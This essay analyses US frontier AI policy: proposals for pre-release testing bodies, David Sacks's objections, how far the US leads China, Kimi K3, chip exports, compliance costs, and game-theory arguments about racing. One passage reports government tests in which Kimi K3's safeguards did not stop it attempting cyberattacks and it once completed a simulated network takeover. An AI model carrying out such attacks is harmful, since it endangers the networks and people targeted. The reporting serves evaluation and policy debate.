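Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a reply to Hassett, develops the objection further. The FDA approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. People who die because a drug has not been approved are hard to identify, so a regulator hears much more about the harmful products it approves than about the useful ones it delays. The article argues that compulsory approval for AI would repeat this harm throughout the economy, because businesses in every sector use AI.

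Drug approval is an imperfect comparison, since it takes years largely because companies must first run trials on patients, whereas under Trump's order the government would get access to a finished model for 30 days. Compulsory review by a regulator might take much longer, unless Congress set a deadline.

In June, Anthropic published a framework, alongside an essay by Dario Amodei, that proposed testing modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft before they carry passengers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) places the framework among several plans that frontier developers had proposed for governing themselves.

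On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a new body to test frontier models, ideally before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model "would be required to pass" them before deployment in the American market, as Marcus quotes Hassabis in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. Developers would also work with the body to fix serious faults found after release.

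Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who co-hosts the "All-In" podcast with Sacks, called it "well reasoned", Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Sacks said it had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). The administration was considering a similar body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, Bloomberg reported in a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

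A month later Sacks turned against it during an argument about Amodei. The investor Gavin Baker had said on "All-In" that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world, a claim Anthropic called "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied on X in mid-August with a long defence of his views on regulation. Sacks answered there that a new agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices known for long queues. He wrote that models would wait in line for testing while China would not accept the same constraints.

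On the podcast, Sacks said that calling the proposed body self-regulating was "a total fig leaf", because it would report to the government and approve models before release. He said Amodei had always wanted an FDA for AI and was now calling it an FAA. Both agencies take years to approve new products, he argued, so "China's gonna win if we do this". Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) prints the remarks at length without naming the episode, but they match Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of the episode released on 21 August.

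Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that Sacks predicted on the same episode that a voluntary scheme would become mandatory. He was right about the plan, but Hassabis had openly said the same in July, when Sacks still saw merit in the plan.

The wait for testing would depend on the number of models and the number of people able to test them. Frontier models are few, while a motor vehicle office serves millions of drivers, so a shortage of testers is the more likely cause of delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale, and the turmoil at CAISI had not helped. Sacks's warning about delay is therefore reasonable for a body set up in a hurry, as Hassabis wanted, but weaker for one that had hired its experts first.

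Sacks also saw the plan as regulatory capture, and argued that FINRA mainly protects big banks from new competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training cost. Such exemptions protect a small company only until its model becomes good enough to compete. They also do not stop the largest developers from shaping the tests if those developers fund the body that writes them. The Council on Foreign Relations article raises the same concern, but it proposes keeping industry money out of writing the standards, not abandoning testing.

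Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, thought Sacks was offering a false choice. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though they have to follow food safety rules. He added that America won the Cold War while strictly regulating nuclear material.

Neither comparison addresses Sacks's concern that safety standards would eventually ban open-weight models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can repair a fault or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for downloaded copies, as opponents of SB 1047 had pointed out, so it could not fully meet a duty to fix faults after release, like the one Hassabis proposed. Amodei said he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. Such rules would be difficult to write, and copies of Chinese open-weight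 models would keep circulating whether or not they had passed an American test.

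## How long the American lead is, and whether China is racing

David Sacks's warning that every month counts depends on how far ahead the United States is. On Fox Business in June 2026, he put the lead at six to nine months, which was reasonable for the best models. But the lead can be measured in at least four ways: by the best model, the best open-weight model, computing power, or the use of AI across the economy. The United States is not ahead on all four, and safety rules for frontier developers mostly concern the best models.

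### Four kinds of lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to match the scores of the best American ones. From 2023 to late 2025 the gap averaged seven months, with a range of four to 14, and every model at the frontier was American. In December 2026 ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also put the gap at six to seven months. It suggests adding about two more because Epoch dates models by their public release, and Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

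The gap may now be growing. In late November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. He cites export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Neither depends on light regulation of American developers.

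Earlier in the year many people thought the gap had almost gone. According to Stanford University's AI Index, it had "effectively closed" because Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3%. On the November scores above, it would be 28%. Different tests and a new American model probably explain most of that jump. The percentages are also a poor measure of how far ahead the United States is in time, since scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy.

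China leads in open-weight models and the best closed models are American, so analysts usually measure the American lead by comparing the best of each. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes Firefox and advocates open models, estimated 4.4 months in September. These figures are lower than Epoch's seven-month estimate mainly because they cover only 2026, when Chinese models were catching up. The gap is wider in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

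Most people who download the largest open-weight models can't run them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top one on the Artificial Analysis index. The practical gap is therefore longer than four months for a small company or a criminal gang without a data centre.

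America's lead in computing power is much larger. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad.

Evidence on AI use across the economy is mixed. Stanford ranked the United States 24th for the share of people using generative AI, at 28.3%, behind Singapore's 61%, according to The Next Web (2026). But 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together have about a tenth of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese models are popular with developers looking for low prices. In August, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models. None of these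 figures measures how many Chinese and American factories, hospitals or offices use AI, which is probably what matters most for economic growth.

### Why the lead stays short

If computing power largely determines ability, a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead longer than six or seven months. IFP calculated from past trends that the lead should be about 13 months, and estimated that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. The evidence for the distillation estimate is thin. It comes partly from experiments that DeepSeek published with R1, although ChinaTalk says others have reached roughly similar results.

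ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding behind the leader. A company a few months behind can copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, buy training data after the price has fallen, and steal secrets. Distillation alone happens on a large scale. Anthropic reported in February that Chinese companies had made 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation, and a campaign by Alibaba that came to light in September involved 151 million.

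When an American company releases a better model, its Chinese competitors get a better model to learn from, which is a serious problem for the premise that speed produces a lasting lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model back for another six months of safety testing, Chinese developers would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limiting the computing power that American companies may use, however, would reduce the lead, though it probably wouldn't eliminate it.

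The argument for delay gets weaker if American companies stop distillation. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If Chinese progress no longer depended on American releases, holding a model back would not slow China down, and the gap between publicly available American and Chinese models would shrink. But Chinese progress would also be slower to begin with, so a delay would be less risky for America.

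Supporters of the race argument can reply that the lead does not have to last long. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI that does AI research to turn a lead of months into a decisive one. Epoch's figures up to 2025 don't show this happening, since the gap rose and fell without steadily widening. But it could still happen, and a month now matters more than it used to. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that China is fewer months behind than before but that "the months are denser now".

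Others worry that China will eventually overtake America because it has more engineers, electricity and data. Qian responds to each point in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't replace advanced chips. Developers in both countries train largely on data from the same, mostly Western, internet.

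Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which means that no lead would be enough to justify a rule. Supporters of the race argument can avoid this conclusion only by saying how large a lead would be enough.

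### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its parameters by 27 July. The model had 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-weight model so far. Four days later, Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with America within "weeks".

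The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model* reports Moonshot's claim that the model came first or second on most of six coding tests, often behind only Anthropic's Fable 5. It came third on an index of nine tests, close behind GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. Judges preferred its website and interface code about 76% of the time, compared with roughly 58% for those two models. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, it was also the first Chinese model to top Arena's coding leaderboard.

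Kimi K3 was less of a bargain than earlier Chinese models. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* gives its average cost as $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8.

CAISI examined the model with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and found a much bigger gap. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One of its two tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the leading American models at 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where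 an attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it a way in. Real attacks would usually be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

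The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting attacks. The comparison therefore understates how useful Kimi K3 would be to a criminal relative to the public versions of American models, which refuse many such requests. The testers called their results preliminary, and they based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The results do not measure the general gap, since Kimi K3 did much better at ordinary coding.

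People who tried the model for other work mostly placed it between these extremes. Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan and now works for OpenAI, thought that in coding sessions it matched the best public models of early 2026, which would put it about four to six months behind. Thezvi's best guess was six months. He also noted that an unofficial estimate of Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend, which would make it roughly the model one should have expected from China that summer.

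According to NDTV, Sacks concluded from Kimi K3 that America couldn't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation. In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed that China was closing the gap but denied that American rules were the reason. He thought the United States should at least consider working with China instead.

Marcus has the stronger argument in this exchange. In July 2026 the only American law that bound frontier developers on safety was California's, which required them to publish plans and report incidents. The longest recent interruption for a leading model was in June, when a Commerce Department directive kept Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks. Moonshot had very likely done most of Kimi K3's training by then. Sacks's warning makes more sense as a prediction about stricter rules that Congress might pass later, but Kimi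 K3 is not evidence for that prediction.

Moonshot's model is evidence that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese developers back less than many Americans had assumed. Days before its release, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". The firm's founder, Dylan Patel, afterwards credited Moonshot's small, talented team and pointed out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, thought distillation alone could not explain the model's results.

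### What China is trying to build

A race in the strong sense requires two countries to pursue the same goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the United States and China are not doing so. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Lawfare essay "The AI Race Isn't Real", whose opening Homeland Security News Wire reprints, rejects the idea that America is in a race it must win at all costs, both as a description of events and as a guide to policy.

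Rendall and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first. Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, but such a programme would need an enormous number of advanced chips, and China is short of them.

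China's published plans, of which the "AI Plus" programme is the main example, focus on using AI throughout the economy. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing wants to use AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services, and is not aiming for artificial general intelligence. If Chan is right, the two governments are partly pursuing different goals, and America could have the best model and still fall behind China in putting AI to use across the economy.

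The Chinese practice of publishing model parameters is also hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage. A government that expected the first superintelligence to decide the contest would probably not let companies give their best models to its rival. Ball was surprised that Beijing allowed it, The Decoder reports, and attributed this mostly to strategic blindness about the risks. He also thought Chinese companies lacked the computing power to serve many customers themselves. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate policy. Chinese planning documents connect open models to common standards, wider use and less dependence on foreign technology, and Xi Jinping called for open-source development at a conference in 2026.

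China is still a serious competitor. Technological self-reliance has been a priority in its last two completed five-year plans, and the state supports the AI industry with money and policy. Chan also testified that China's military and security agencies want AI for both attack and defence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who wants American companies to slow down, assumes that Chinese developers would pull ahead if the Americans slowed by more than their lead.

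China's intentions also matter less than the sceptics sometimes suggest, because a Chinese company could build a dangerously powerful model to win customers, whatever Beijing planned. The sceptics have a good case against the claim that China's government is racing for world domination, but a weaker one against the claim that Chinese developers will keep going if Americans stop. Rendall and colleagues add that American talk of a race could persuade China to start one.

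Chinese AI developers already work under rules that are stricter than America's in one respect. Under regulations in force since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice, this works much like a licence. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. National standards bodies have published a broader safety framework, whose 2024 and 2025 versions covered the risks of AI helping people with weapons and of humans losing control of AI, but these versions were voluntary.

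Sacks's complaint that American models would wait in line for testing while China refused the same constraint is therefore only partly right. Chinese models already wait for approval, but officials mainly check them for political content. Kimi K3 will attempt cyberattacks, which suggests that the Chinese system does little about the dangers that American safety bills address. Still, Chinese companies narrowed the gap in early 2026 while they needed the government's permission to launch. They might have moved faster without that requirement, but their progress weakens the argument that a country with compulsory review must lose the race.

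### Chip sales to China

If computing power is America's largest advantage, whether officials allow its sale to China is a good test of how seriously they take the race. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China.

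Trump said the sales would support American jobs, and he wanted the government to receive 25% of the proceeds. Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. The administration also wanted the sales to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, a reason Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given on CNBC in July 2025 when officials reopened sales of the H20. On this view, a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, and Huawei will use the money to make better chips.

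There is some evidence for this. Jin and colleagues cite research suggesting that the controls pushed China towards making its own substitutes. They also found that Chinese developers began copying and adapting more open AI software around the times Washington tightened its rules, while American developers hardly changed. This is a correlation, and China wanted self-reliance long before the controls. If Beijing intends to replace Nvidia whatever America does, selling Nvidia chips to China may only help Chinese developers until the replacements are ready.

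Thezvi calls it "actively suicidal" to respond to better Chinese models by selling China the computing power to run them and build even better ones. Rendall and colleagues see the H200 decision as a sign that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. According to Lau and colleagues, 150,000 of the chips were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. The New York Times found that other approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

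None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, so the decision can't explain Kimi K3. But it shows what officials were prepared to allow. The administration approved hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which would help a Chinese developer far more than the thing it fought, a safety plan on an American company's website.

On 16 November, however, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres in other countries, the practice Patel had described in July. An official could defend both licensing sales and restricting rentals by saying that a licence lets the government choose the buyer, while anyone could use a rented chip. That defence depends on the department choosing buyers carefully, and the Times' findings suggest it had not.

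By then chip sales had become a much bigger political issue. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had been accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

On the day of his return, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. Members of both parties also tried to add chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill, which Congress had not finished by early December. The strictest proposal, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. A ban written into law would take the decision away from the Commerce Department and bind later presidents too. Speaker Mike Johnson had warned in September that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race, but he and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, supported using the bill to impose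 new restrictions on American chip companies.

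## Whether safety rules slow AI down, and whether speed makes a country safer

When the best American models are only six or seven months ahead of China's, a safety rule affects the race if it delays developers by a noticeable part of that lead. The delay depends mostly on the kind of rule. A company can write a required report while it trains its next model, but a licensing rule stops it from selling a model until the licence is granted.

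### What a reporting duty costs

The most relevant official estimate comes from a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under Biden and never finalised. In the Federal Register (2024), the department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. They would have had to report large training runs and computing clusters every quarter, then answer the department's questions about security and test results within 30 days.

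In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divides the total hours by 15 companies to get 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of one person's work. This is the lowest average the estimate allows. If only five companies had been covered, it would have been 1,000 hours.

Industry groups told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. CCIA (2024) called quarterly reports too heavy a burden, but it proposed reporting once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play compliance officers, and their estimates for the first year ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours per company. These estimates are weak evidence, and Rinehart calls all such estimates "heroic". But even 1,140 hours would cost only about $115,000 at the hourly rate for lawyers that Rinehart takes from a Californian study. The highest figure in the article, $815,500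 a year, comes from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company. It is less than 0.2% of $500 million, the revenue at which the main duties in state law begin.

Official estimates of the time and money that paperwork takes are often badly wrong. Rinehart cites a federal review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Even if the Commerce figure were several times too low, the actual burden would still be small for companies of this size.

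Nobody appears to have measured what California's SB 53 has cost developers. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis covers costs to the state and lists several of them as unknown. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that compliance with the European Union's AI Act could account for 17% of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are for AI systems in general, so they don't show what SB 53 costs frontier developers. For a frontier model that cost $100 million to train, €400,000 would be less than 1% of the training cost.

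SB 53 also imposes no waiting period. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, a developer must publish a report before it releases or modifies a frontier model, covering the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of risk assessments. It can release the model the same day. The law would delay a release only if the company had not finished its assessments, or if its own safety plan required it to hold back a dangerous model. The burden could grow in New York, where, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), regulators can write further rules.

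Staff time may be a better measure than money, though. Few people can test a model for dangerous abilities, and a company may have to take them off other work to do it. Nobody seems to have measured how much this delays the other work either, or how much time developers have lost to reporting duties.

### How long approval takes

Two episodes in June 2026 give a rough idea of how long a release can be delayed when the government can stop it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request to OpenAI on 25 June. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the public launch of GPT-5.6 for 9 July, after officials had tested the model.

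OpenAI agreed to that delay under some pressure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Sam Altman against a public release without approval.

A delay of two or three weeks is roughly a tenth of the American lead. Neither company had to stop training its next model, so they mainly lost sales and the chance to learn from users. But these reviews were hurried and dealt mostly with hacking, and a permanent agency might also have to test for biological weapons and loss of control.

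Abiri uses drug approval to argue that deadlines work. The Food and Drug Administration's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. This is a good reason to write a deadline into any licensing law. It is also some of the best evidence that approval systems delay products, because 9.9 months is still longer than the American lead in AI and doesn't include the years of trials before a company applies.

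China offers more direct evidence. Abiri cites reports that regulators held back Baidu's chatbot for about six months while they completed a compulsory security assessment. Abiri rightly takes this as a sign that China is no "wild west", but six months is a serious delay. Later approvals were faster. Eleven companies had received approval by early September 2023, less than a month after the rules took effect, and most leading models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard. Much of Baidu's delay may therefore have come from going first. Frontier developers could face similar delays because they often go first, with models that can do things no tester has seen before.

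### Whether good rules help innovation

Abiri also argues that well-designed rules can speed up innovation, relying heavily on environmental law. Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies as confirming that environmental regulation drives innovation, and credits California's zero-emission vehicle mandate with starting the electric car revolution that produced Tesla. The argument draws on the Porter hypothesis that a good standard pushes companies to find improvements worth more than the cost of complying.

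In another review that Abiri cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato conclude more cautiously that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can prompt innovation in cleaner technologies. This is good evidence against the fear that regulation cripples an industry, but it doesn't show that regulation speeds one up.

The comparison with AI has other limits. An emissions standard rewards inventions that reduce emissions, and an AI safety law could similarly encourage better ways to test and control models without producing a more capable one. Carmakers also had years to adapt, while the American lead in AI is a matter of months. California's standard binds Toyota as much as Ford because the state can keep cars that fail it off the road, but it can't easily stop people from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

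Abiri's financial evidence has different problems. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox" in which companies test new products under supervision, and those companies were authorised 40% faster than under the usual process. This compares one approval process with another, so it can help in designing a licence but not in deciding whether to require one. Companies that completed the tests also attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but better companies were probably more likely to complete them. In a survey about digital assets, not AI, 57% of institutional investors called clear regulation the main driver of growth.

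Abiri has a better case on Europe. The legal scholar Anu Bradford attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, JD Vance was wrong in Paris to treat European privacy law as a warning about what safety rules would do to American AI. But she accepts that such laws impose real costs on small firms.

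Abiri concedes that bad regulation can do a lot of damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Frontier safety laws avoid much of this by exempting small companies from the main duties. On the available evidence, a reporting requirement is very unlikely to make America lose its lead, but a licensing requirement with no deadline for approval could.

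### The security case for speed

The oldest argument for speed is deterrence. Abiri traces it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who held that a much stronger side doesn't need to fight to get what it wants, and that a weaker side would be foolish to attack it. A country with far better AI for intelligence, hacking and military planning might deter its enemies in the same way. Some strategists add that these advantages would compound, so a country that fell behind could never catch up.

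Cyber defence is a more immediate reason to avoid delay, which can leave hospitals and banks with weaker tools while attackers improve theirs. OpenAI similarly complained that the review of GPT-5.6 "keeps the best tools" from people who need them.

Speed could also help a country set standards. If businesses around the world build on American models, American companies and officials will have more say over how those models handle security and privacy, and a later Chinese competitor will have to persuade customers to switch.

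Biden's Commerce Department accepted much of the military case for speed but used it to justify reporting duties for developers. In its 2024 proposal, the department argued that other governments were building frontier models into their defences and that American military suppliers had to do so as well. It also warned that unpredictable models could cause fatal accidents and that officials could not rely on a model without knowing how its developer had tested it.

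Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the most ambitious case for speed before rejecting it. By racing, they mean making speed the main aim of policy, which includes refusing rules that would slow one's own developers. The case rests on four assumptions:

- artificial general intelligence is feasible soon;
- whoever controls it first will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world;
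- a country's security and prosperity depend on who that is;
- a rival is already racing or probably will.

Supporters of racing can also argue that slowing down would do little for safety. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, because a method that controls a weak model may fail on a strong one, and they may eventually need powerful models to do some of the research. If so, slowing the development of powerful models would also delay safety research.

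### The security case against speed

The main objection to the first part of this case is that a country may be unable to stop rivals from stealing what it builds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework with five levels of cybersecurity, in which only the highest protects a company from a determined state. In 2025 most observers put AI companies at level two or three, and the authors thought a few months' work would not raise them to level four or five. If Chinese spies can steal a model's parameters, faster American work also gives China a better model.

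They also doubt that a small lead would be enough. A country with AI at "level 30" might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If AI begins to improve itself, a small lead could grow quickly, as supporters of racing expect. But that rapid progress would also make the AI harder to control, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage.

Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) argues that slowing American AI work would also slow China's, because of distillation. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace compares the United States to a speedboat and China to a water-skier behind it, who must slow down if the boat does.

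The analogy also shows where the argument is weak. When a boat slows, the skier keeps gliding towards it for a while. A Chinese company that is six months behind could spend those months learning from American models already on sale, so the gap would shrink before China had to slow down. Chinese companies may also not depend entirely on American models. Some researchers thought Kimi K3's results were too good to come from copying alone, and a Chinese company that could make progress by itself might overtake the American ones. As ChinaTalk suggested, the argument works best for rules that delay a model's release while research continues.

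Faster releases also give hostile users better tools. Business Standard cites a September 2026 report in which Anthropic described five cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Rules on safeguards could reduce this danger but wouldn't remove it, because a determined user could switch to an open-weight model with weaker protections.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that safety researchers need time with each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study a model before a stronger one replaces it. Much safety work also consists of tests for dangerous abilities, which are of little use if a company feels unable to stop when its model fails one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some dangers have no technical solution. For example, a perfectly obedient AI could still help a small group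 seize power, and the laws and agreements that might prevent this take time to write. Their argument is less persuasive if AI systems soon do most of the safety research, because a short period might then be enough.

A race could also start a war. Rendall and colleagues worry that governments would automate more military decisions, leaving less time to think in a crisis, and that two countries could each believe they would win because AI is hard to count and compare. A country that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might strike early. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. If he is right, there is less reason to fear a sudden attack, but also less reason to expect that winning the race would let America dominate other countries. Rendall and colleagues reply that even an unjustified fear can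 make a government quick to attack.

### Whether one country should race alone

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the choice as a game between two countries. In the version that favors racing, each country gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. They cut the payoff from a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

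This is true only in a narrow sense. If the rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not. But if the rival races, the country still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so racing is never worse and is sometimes better. The authors' argument therefore also requires that holding back makes the rival less likely to race. With their payoffs, holding back is the better choice only if it cuts the chance of the rival racing by more than a third. They warn that their numbers only rank the outcomes, so the exact fraction means little, but the argument still depends on how much America can influence China.

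Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest two ways to increase that influence. The first, proposed by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is for countries to threaten to sabotage any project that seems close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time, but they worry that it could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. They prefer the second, agreements backed by inspection and penalties, though they admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

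### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competitors can end up taking risks that hurt all of them. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

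A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

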